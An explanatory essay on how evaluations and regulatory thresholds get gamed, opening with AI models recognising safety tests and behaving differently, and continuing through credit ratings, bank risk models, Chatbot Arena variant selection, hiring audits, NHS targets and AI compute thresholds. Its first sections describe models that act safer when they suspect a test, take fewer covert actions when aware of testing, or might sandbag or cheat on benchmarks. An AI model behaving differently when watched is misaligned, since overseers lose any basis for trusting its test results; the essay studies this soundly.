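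The third approach is closer to what Contag and colleagues did with the engine software. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of six models. In all six, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the information is present, but the models may not use it, and the probe may partly detect other differences between the two sets of prompts.

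Researchers can go further with *steering*, which means strengthening or suppressing the activity linked to test recognition and seeing whether the model behaves differently. Steering can give evidence that recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, although it may also disturb other things in the model. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually don't have for commercial models. Even with access, they have a harder job than Contag and colleagues, because a neural network has no labelled variable for test mode like the one in an engine's software.

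### What this does to a pass mark

A regulator that requires a 95% refusal rate presumes that the chatbot will behave the same way after it passes. Suppose instead that a chatbot refuses 99% of harmful requests when it takes them for a test and 80% when it doesn't. It recognises 85% of test requests, and mistakes 20% of real ones for a test. Its refusal rates are then:

- in the test: 0.85 × 99% + 0.15 × 80% = about 96%
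- in use: 0.20 × 99% + 0.80 × 80% = about 84%

The chatbot passes the test, where it fails to refuse about 4% of harmful requests, but in use it fails to refuse about 16%. A rival that fails to refuse 6% both in the test and in use is safer, but it doesn't pass.

The gap between test and real-use results equals the change in the model's behaviour when it suspects a test, here 19 percentage points, multiplied by how much more often it suspects one during tests than during real use, here 85% − 20% = 65 percentage points. The result is a little over 12 points. If either factor is zero, the score is as good a guide to real use as it would be for an unaware model. This can be true even of a model that recognises every test, as long as recognising a test doesn't change its behaviour. Volkswagen's software was so effective because both factors were large.

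As with the official emissions figures, a regulator couldn't correct every score by the same amount, because models differ in how well they recognise tests, and probably in how they respond.

### Does behaviour change, and in which direction?

Models can recognise many tests. Whether they behave differently as a result is less certain, and *EvalDetectBench* doesn't measure it. The best evidence comes from steering experiments, in which researchers strengthen or suppress a model's recognition of tests. Li and colleagues cite work by two academic groups and by Anthropic, including its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which steering changed behaviour relevant to safety. This shows that recognition can affect behaviour in the models and situations the researchers chose, but not how large the effect is in an ordinary safety test.

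Behaving differently under test may also make a model look safer than it is. In September 2025 work, Apollo and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, when they were more aware of being tested, and more when they were less aware. This pattern should worry a regulator, but the scenarios were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the result can't be used to correct other scores.

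A model that thinks it is in a simulation may also behave worse, because nothing it does has real consequences, and so look more dangerous than it is. In a test of ability, a model could deliberately underperform and seem less capable of causing harm. It could also use the fact that it is being tested to cheat, like the agents on CheatBench that went looking for answers, and seem more capable. A score is therefore less certain when the model recognizes the test, even if it is unclear whether the score is too high or too low.

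### Why nobody has to intend it

People designed, debated and approved Volkswagen's software. An AI developer could also deliberately build a system that behaves differently under test, as Issues in Science and Technology points out, but ordinary training could produce the same behavior unintentionally.

Developers train a model to behave well by rewarding good behaviour in situations they set up. A model that behaves well only in situations resembling training and testing could earn the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere. If developers never see the first model in other situations, the reward does not favour the second, so they can still get the first even if they sincerely want the second.

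There is some evidence that a model can begin to reason about how it is being judged even when its training aims only to improve its abilities. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Apollo that this happened with OpenAI's model o3. This evidence falls well short of showing that a model learned to hide bad behaviour, because the model would also need to have bad behaviour to hide.

A lack of intent can make enforcement harder. Prosecutors could use Volkswagen's internal emails and meeting records, and the engineers who objected in 2006 could in principle have gone to the authorities. If training accidentally produces a system that behaves differently under test, there may be no such emails and no potential whistleblower, and a law that bans only deliberate test detection would not apply.

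### How much it matters, and more realistic tests

Some of the figures on recognition are less alarming than they sound. Three-quarters of the test records in *EvalDetectBench* were chat-style, and many were short questions and answers. A person would also recognise a multiple-choice chemistry question as a test, and recognising it does no harm if the model answers as well as it can. Recognition matters most in tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it will deceive a user.

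An AUROC of 0.76 also means that, given one test and one real conversation, the model rates the real one as more likely to be the test about a quarter of the time, even when told to look for tests. In ordinary use, tests are presumably rare. If one conversation in a thousand were a test, and a model caught 80% of tests but wrongly suspected 20% of real conversations, only about 0.4% of its suspicions would be right. A model that behaved badly only when it was sure nobody was watching would therefore have few good opportunities. These errors are less reassuring if a model behaves well only when something clearly looks like a test, because it would treat most real conversations as real.

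Realistic tasks seem to remove some of the clues that a model is being tested. Li and colleagues included GDPval, which uses tasks from real occupations, and a set of software problems taken from real projects. When they asked GPT-5.4 whether the motive behind each record was to get practical work done or to measure performance, it chose measurement for at most 5% of them. Asked where the same records came from, it said a test more than 89% of the time. The tasks looked like real work to the model, but something else about the records indicated that they came from a test.

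OpenAI has proposed starting from real conversations instead, removing the last response and having the model under test write a new one, so that the user's side is genuine. Li and colleagues tried a version of this with conversations from other models and found that the original model's style still affected the ratings, even after they regenerated the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the one under test. A developer can take these from its own service, subject to its users' privacy, but an outside tester has to ask the developer for them or use what users have made public.

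## Who runs the test and which results are reported

Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during tests, and some AI models seem to as well. A score can also mislead when the product's behavior doesn't change, because the company being tested may choose the tester, run the test itself, or collect several results and publish only the best. Bond issuers, banks, AI developers and employers have all had at least one of these options.

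### Credit ratings and who pays for them

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, with AAA at the top. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote these grades into its rules on how much capital securities firms must hold. A firm could hold less capital against a bond if SEC-recognised agencies had given the bond a good grade. Rules for banks, insurers and money-market funds also used ratings, so who was allowed to buy a bond could depend on its grade.

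Credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Around 1970 they began charging the issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Issuers paid because many investors wouldn't, or legally couldn't, buy unrated bonds. Relying on issuers' fees gave the agencies a reason to be generous, but no single company's bonds brought in enough money to be worth risking their reputation.

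Structured debt weakened that restraint. A bank would pool, say, $100 million of mortgages and sell claims on them in layers called tranches, with the bottom tranches absorbing the first losses. If the top tranche is $80 million, it loses nothing until the pool has lost $20 million. If an agency requires only $15 million of protection for a AAA rating, the bank can sell $85 million of AAA debt backed by the same mortgages. A few investment banks arranged many of these deals, and they could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion before deciding which to hire, a practice known as *rating shopping*.

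*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows that ratings shopping inflates credit ratings even if every agency is honest. If several agencies make unbiased errors and the issuer publishes only the most favourable rating, the published ratings are too high on average. The bias is larger for more complex debt because the agencies disagree more about it.

Evidence from before 2008 suggests that issuers shopped for favourable grades and that agencies also inflated some of them. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that tranches graded by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers had dropped the less favourable opinions. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, a type of structured debt. They found that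 a leading agency had often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its own main model implied, and that the deals with the largest adjustments later had the worst downgrades. Neither study can establish how much of the collapse came from the agencies' incentives, because the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide at once.

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and find other standards of creditworthiness. This reduced the ratings' legal importance, but issuers still paid for their own ratings.

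### Banks that measure their own risk

Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers default. Under the simpler approach in Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in Germany in 2007, a loan to a company typically counted at its full value. The minimum requirement was 8%, so a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent. The alternative let a bank estimate each borrower's probability of default and put it into a formula that determined how much of the loan counted. If the formula counted half the loan, the bank needed €4.

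*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) used German loan records to compare the banks' default estimates with actual defaults. The estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a bank had predicted 15 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, the actual number would be 20 to 25.

To distinguish self-serving forecasts from merely bad ones, the researchers compared estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement with estimates that didn't. The supervisor approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time, and a model's estimates affected how much capital the bank needed only after approval. Two banks lending to the same company could therefore both have to estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, when only one of them would need less capital if its estimate was low. Estimates for the same firm in the same year were systematically lower when capital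 depended on them.

The most damaging evidence is that banks charged higher interest on the loans whose capital depended on their own estimates, even though they had reported those loans as safer. This suggests that they knew about the risk. They might instead have charged more because the borrowers had few other lenders to turn to, but that would not explain why the underestimates were largest where they saved the most capital. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so lowering a low estimate saves much more capital than lowering a high one by the same amount. The gap between capital and actual losses was also wider when banks could choose more of the formula's inputs. The published version under the same title (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) adds that the banks with the most to gain underreported risk the most.

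The supervisor had certified every model. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and it is hard to see how any supervisor could have checked them all. Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules, but these have a drawback too. A flat charge requires as much capital for a loan to a very safe company as for a loan to a risky one, which makes lending to the risky company relatively attractive.

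An AI developer that runs its own safety evaluations is in much the same position as these banks, because it knows its model better than outsiders do and benefits from a good score. The German study worked because the interest rates the banks charged gave a second estimate of the same risk, made with their own money at stake. AI regulators could look for a similar second estimate, for instance by comparing what a developer reports to them with what it tells its insurer.

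### The best of ten equal models

A developer can also choose which result to publish when someone else runs the test. Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI models, lets anyone enter a request and vote between two anonymous answers. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each opponent. An AI model's score is an estimate, because it depends on which requests and voters the model happened to get.

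Suppose a developer submits ten variants of a chatbot that are all equally good, so that only luck separates their scores. The typical size of the random error in a score is called the *standard error*. The chance that all ten scores fall below the true level is 1 in 1,024, so the highest of them is almost certainly too high. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average excess of the best of N scores, in standard errors, is

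N × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x, Φ is the share of the curve below x, and the integral runs over all values of x. For ten variants this comes to about 1.54.

The table converts this into points using a standard error of 11, roughly what the Arena's published margins of error imply for a model tested in March 2025.

| Equal variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | In Arena points |
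|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A chatbot that falls just short of a safety threshold might have a one-in-four chance of passing the test by luck. If its developer can run the test ten times and report one result, the chance of at least one pass is more than nine in ten.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for this behaviour in records of about 2 million votes on the Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The Arena had let some developers test several variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They found none from academic laboratories.

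They also tested this by submitting two identical copies of a small model, without telling the Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069. The difference is well within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The second experiment is closer to what developers do, since real variants differ. The variant with the best score then tends to be both better than average and lucky. If the true levels of ten variants typically differ by 20 points and the standard error is 11, the best score should be about 35 points above the variants' average, with about 27 points from real differences and 8 from luck. Singh and colleagues simulated this kind of selection, but they report the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50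 points for 20 variants in another, so neither figure is reliable.

The Arena's operators disputed the paper, replying that every developer was free to submit more models and that it made no sense to publish scores for models that nobody outside the company could use. Testing before release does have a legitimate use, which is to learn which variant people prefer. But open access wouldn't remove the bias. It would let every developer benefit from it, and those that could afford the most variants would benefit most. Collecting fresh votes on the chosen model after release would remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but not the real part, which reflects what Arena voters like and may have little to do with how well the model does other work.

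Private testing also gives a developer more of the voters' requests to train on. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test resembling the Arena from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received less than a third.

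Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and that they began the study after their own model seemed to appear in too few votes. The researchers want the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Publishing every score would let readers correct for luck, since a best score of 1,300 from 27 attempts is weaker evidence than the same score from a single attempt.

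### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Since July 2023, these employers have had to commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary, including numerical results, on their websites.

The main figure in an audit is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 27 of 100 women, the rates are 30% and 27%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9. The law sets no minimum, but federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Employers therefore have a strong reason to keep their ratios at 0.8 or higher.

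For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 telling applicants about a tool.

Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell how many of the 95% with no visible audit were breaking the law. The study calls this "null compliance". An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit somewhere that nobody can find. It may also have decided that its tool isn't covered, because the law applies only if the tool's output replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their own decisions. Of the 26 employers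 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

An employer may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the audits the researchers found were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule, and several auditing firms had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Employers have good financial reasons to do this, since by the study's calculation the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The small number of published ratios below 0.8 is consistent with the published audits being a favourable selection, though the interviews don't prove that they are.

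*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later found that 53% of the 116 audits it gathered contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier count, because the 13 distinct reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each, and with that many ratios per audit, a small share of low ratios can put at least one in a large share of audits. Still, the finding shows that some employers publish unflattering figures.

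Even a posted audit may reveal little. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose that in the example above another 30 applicants didn't state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall to 27/130, or 21%, and the impact ratio to 0.69. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.46. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the same mix as among the known applicants, the share of ratios below 0.8 fell to 28%.

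Some audits had even less to do with real hiring, though much of this was within the rules. The law allows test data when there isn't enough real data, and some auditors used randomly generated scores, which can't reveal whether a tool is biased. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants.

The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law over its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.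 The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them wouldn't know to complain. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the department received very few complaints and didn't consistently use the technical help available from another city office. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which don't change employers' discretion over scope.

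### Auditors for frontier AI

Many proposals for AI safety go further than a published number and ask for outside auditors with access to a company's confidential information. The most detailed recent one is by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They write that developers can currently strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft, uses unreleased models internally and makes decisions about safety. Auditors would choose their own metrics instead of checking the ones the company has picked. Their conclusions would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer held, because a model can change within days.

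The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which is the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access and take less on trust. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so a careful audit could conclude that a company is unsafe. A buyer could easily mistake a level-2 audit for a level-2 safety grade.

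One objection is that auditors paid by developers would recreate the conflict of interest in credit ratings. The incentives could be worse in one respect, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. An auditor that upset one of them might lose a large part of its income, much as a rating agency could when an investment bank took its structured debt elsewhere. If the law also required a favourable audit before a model could be released, the developer would have even more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

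Brundage and colleagues take the objection seriously and propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between an auditing firm and a developer. They also want an oversight body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees auditors of public companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from a larger market, although authorship doesn't mean that they endorse every claim.

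These safeguards deal more fully with who chooses the auditor than with who pays, where the proposal says only that alternatives need urgent exploration. The history of credit ratings suggests that how auditors are paid will be hard to change. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate new structured debt, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The final law replaced the board with a study, and the SEC never set up a board.

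An audit can still be useful when the client pays for it. Companies also pay for their own financial audits, and investors rely on them, partly because an auditor who signs false accounts can face lawsuits and lose its licence. AI auditors don't yet face comparable penalties, and there is no settled standard for judging whether an audit was negligent. Illinois will require audits of frontier AI developers from 2028, which leaves little time to develop the penalties and the standard.

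## Numerical thresholds and the ways under them

Employers in New York have a strong reason to get a hiring tool's impact ratio up to 0.8, and much less reason to go further. Any duty that starts or stops at a single value gives people near that value a similar reason to get onto the less burdensome side, whether by improving slightly, holding back slightly or altering the record. English ambulance services and hospitals had such targets, and the results included falsified times and, it seems, fewer deaths. Some AI laws now set thresholds for the computing used to train a model, and developers have several ways to build a stronger model without crossing them.

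### How bunching shows up in records

Suppose a law imposes duties costing €5 million on any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing, and a developer loses €1 million in sales for every 1% by which it shrinks its training run. A developer that planned to be 3% over the limit will shrink the run, because that costs €3 million and saves €5 million. A developer that planned to be 8% over will pay for the duties. The range from 0% to 5% above the limit therefore empties, and the developers that would have been there pile up just below the limit. Economists call this *bunching*.

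To measure bunching at a threshold, researchers estimate what the records would look like without the threshold. They fit a smooth curve to the data well away from the threshold and extend it through the region nearby. The surplus over the curve on the favourable side is the *excess mass*, and the shortfall on the other side is the *missing mass*. For example, if the curve predicts that 50,000 patients will leave a hospital department in the last ten minutes before a deadline, but the records show 90,000, the excess is 40,000. About 40,000 patients should then be missing from the period after the deadline.

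Bunching at a threshold shows that people responded to it, but not how. Hospital records can show a patient leaving before the deadline either because doctors treated the patient faster or because someone altered the departure time.

A threshold can also hold good performers back. Bevan and Hood make this point in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), which compares English health targets with Soviet production plans. Soviet planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a sensible factory director beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%. A fixed target that is the same for everyone avoids that problem, but an organisation well above it loses nothing by slipping back towards it.

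### Eight minutes for an ambulance

In the late 1990s the British government told ambulance services in England to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes, starting in 2001. From 2002 it also gave each service a public rating of zero to three stars. A service that reached fewer than 65% of these calls in time could get no stars, which put its chief executive's job at risk. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that 3 of 32 services met the target in the year to March 2001, and 26 of 31 met it four years later. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same target without star ratings, and their services stayed below 60%. After repeated failures, the Welsh government lowered its target to 65% and then to 60%.

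Some of the English improvement was false. In accurate records, the number of responses falls gradually, with some noise, as the response time gets longer. Inspectors found services whose records had a spike at eight minutes and a sudden drop after it. To test these, they fitted a line to the number of calls answered between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the cases they judged significant, the actual number was outside the 95% prediction interval. About a third of services had "corrected" some times by hand. One service had a spike at every minute, but this was because staff rounded times to the nearest minute.

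The inspectors estimated that even the largest corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, while results had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Most of the recorded improvement therefore seems to have been real. Bevan and Hamblin worry more about manipulation that leaves no spike. The share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and services started timing calls at different moments. A service could also downgrade a call after the ambulance arrived late. Staff at many services alleged this, though inspectors found hard evidence of it only once. In 2006 an audit found inaccurate records at six of 31 services, and some had reclassified calls afterwards. Staff at the Wiltshire service altered the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls in 2005 and 2006, up to three years after inspectors had named it among the worst offenders.

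The target also did not reward speed in proportion to its medical benefit. In a Scottish study of cardiac arrests that ambulance crews reached within 14 minutes, 6% of patients survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that 8% to 10% would have survived if crews had arrived in five to eight minutes. Every minute probably matters, but the target counted a response that took 8.01 minutes as a failure even if the patient survived. Less urgent calls had no eight-minute target, and the share that crews reached within eight minutes hardly changed. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes a later review that replaced the eight-minute target with a seven-minute one based on when the right vehicle arrives.

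### Four hours in an emergency department

From 2004, English hospitals also had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The target fell to 95% in late 2010. This rule set two thresholds, a time limit for each patient and a percentage for each hospital. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the weekly 95% target paid a fine equivalent to about $300 for each patient who stayed more than four hours, while it earned about $140 from the average emergency visit.

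In official figures, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. Bevan and Hood describe how hospitals achieved some of this improvement. Departures peaked at the four-hour mark. Doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have made those ambulances slower to reach other people. To meet a separate 12-hour limit on waiting for a bed, hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

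Patients also reported longer waits than hospitals recorded. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had. One hospital met a separate waiting-time target, for new eye appointments, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody could say how much of the improvement in English health care was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. They also warn that gaming can spread as honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

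The four-hour target also seems to have saved lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) studied 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no waiting times from before the target and no comparable hospitals without it, so they estimated its effect from the bunching of departures near the deadline. They counted departures in ten-minute intervals and fitted a curve to them, leaving out the period from 180 to 400 minutes after arrival. They chose the start of this period by eye, and moved the end until the number of departures missing after the deadline, compared with the curve, equalled the number of extra departures before it. They estimated that the target shortened visits by 21 minutes on average for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes for those who moved from after the deadline to before it.

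The researchers checked whether staff had written down false times. If staff record waiting times honestly, the times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often. The final digits suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. Many hospitals also narrowly missed the target and paid large fines, which they could have avoided by falsifying a few more records.

Deaths are harder to analyse because the patients who leave just before four hours include some who would otherwise have stayed longer and may be sicker. Gruber and colleagues calculated the death rate they would expect from that mix of patients and compared it with the actual rate. Deaths within 30 days were 14% lower among affected patients. If 20 in 1,000 would otherwise have died, that is about three fewer deaths. After a year, the reduction had shrunk to 3%. The published version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023),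 reports the same 14%.

The target also led doctors to order more tests and admit more patients. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been placeholders that stopped the clock, and they raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%. The extra admissions probably didn't cause the fall in deaths, which was largest among the patients whose waits fell most and varied little with differences in admissions. The researchers acknowledge in a VoxEU summary that this comparison isn't causal. A later study of more than 5 million English patients also linked longer waits to deaths. It found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*.

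The mortality result assumes that hospitals didn't speed up some patients at the expense of those who would have left within three hours anyway. It also assumes that the patients who moved ahead of the deadline were typical of those with long waits. The researchers tested both assumptions and found little sign of a problem. Their estimate covers only the effect of the incentive to meet the deadline, given the staff and computer systems that hospitals had already added because of the target.

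Both findings can be true. Bevan and Hood treat the peak at four hours as gaming, while Gruber and colleagues show that a similar peak some years later consisted mostly of patients who really did leave sooner. But hospital records start when a patient enters the department, so they don't include time spent in an ambulance outside, or what happened to anyone else who needed that ambulance. Bevan himself defended the policy in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), arguing that it had brought real improvements in care.

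### The computing thresholds in AI law

An AI model's danger is hard to measure directly, so several AI laws base their thresholds on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train the model. This number works as a proxy because of *scaling laws*, the finding that models improve fairly predictably with more computing, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

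Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of models above it must publish a report when they release a model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶.

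Neither number comes from a measured level of danger. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) trace 10²⁶ from 2023 policy papers to President Biden's executive order on AI that October, and call the number arbitrary. They list outside estimates of 2.2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini 1.5. By those estimates, the American limit of 10²⁶ was just above the leading models of the time, and the European limit of 10²⁵ was just below them. At the end of 2024, about 20 models seemed to exceed 10²⁵ and none was known to exceed 10²⁶, according to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Outside estimates have since put some newer models above 10²⁶ too.

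President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but by then the number had spread to state legislation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost threshold of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and questioned whether regulation should be based on cost and computing or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which also used the 10²⁶ threshold. Anchoring may have helped the number survive, though keeping a definition that developers already know also has a practical benefit.

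### Building a stronger model below the limit

Developers often estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed the threshold. The two models would probably be almost equally capable.

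Suppose the developer trains the smaller version and then *fine-tunes* it, training it further on selected material to improve particular skills. If this takes another 15% of the original computing, the total is 1.035 × 10²⁵. The AI Act counts cumulative computing, and its preamble includes fine-tuning, so the developer is now over the limit. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning, but Biden's order was unclear about it.

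The answer is less clear if a second company does the fine-tuning. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this model, so a second company could add just under that amount and produce a model trained with almost 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total without meeting the one-third criterion. The original developer would also have stayed below 10²⁵. But the Commission describes the one-third criterion as indicative, and it can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as posing systemic risk.

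Pistillo and Villalobos recommend a stricter figure for the American order, counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original computing. They found that fine-tuning raises a model's general performance by about 2% when it reaches 14.4%. The European criterion can reasonably be higher because it has a different purpose, deciding who is responsible for the modified model. Neither figure would reliably catch a specialist model, because a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly improve a narrow skill. Minerva, a Google model, made large gains on difficult maths problems after fine-tuning on mathematics that used less than a tenth of the original computing.

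Other techniques can reduce the computing needed to train a model. In *distillation*, a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, which takes less computing than learning everything from raw data. In *model expansion*, a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. The table applies Pistillo and Villalobos's estimates to a model that would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train from scratch, twice the EU's threshold.

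| Technique | Estimated saving in training computing | Training computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation and similar reuse | Up to about 10 times | As little as 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | 4.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer | About 100 times | About 2 × 10²³ |

Model expansion leaves the model over the limit at the low end of its range. The first two rows also depend on whether the law counts the computing used for the earlier model. Pistillo and Villalobos thought that neither the American order nor the AI Act settled this for distillation when the earlier model was below the limit. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. All these savings are rough estimates because they come from experiments designed for other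 purposes.

### When the computing comes later

The method in the last row of the table is the hardest to address with a training threshold. A developer can improve a finished model without adding to its training total by letting it reason for longer before it answers, or by having it write many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more computing per answer can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training. Two copies of the same model can therefore have very different abilities, depending on how much computing their users devote to each answer.

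Cost limits this trade, because a developer pays for training once but pays for extra reasoning with every answer. A company with millions of users may find it cheaper to train a bigger model. Someone who needs only a few good answers, such as an attacker looking for one flaw in a bank's software, may be able to afford the extra reasoning. A training threshold is therefore likely to be least informative about rare, high-value uses, which include some of the most dangerous ones.

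Gupta and colleagues argue more broadly that size was never a good guide to danger. They compare two models that pick out objects in images, which is useful both for assessing storm damage and for choosing military targets. The smaller model had about one-eighteenth as many parameters but scored 81.7 on a standard test, compared with 73.4 for the larger one. This is good evidence that a small specialized model can beat a large general one at one task, but it doesn't show that small models can match large ones in general. Gupta and colleagues also point to image classifiers that became more accurate within a year while using 42% fewer operations. But those are the operations needed to classify a single image, which a training threshold doesn't count.

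Biden's order included a lower limit of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a specialist model could be dangerous at a much smaller size. SB 53 kept the general limit but not the biological one.

### Has anyone stayed under on purpose?

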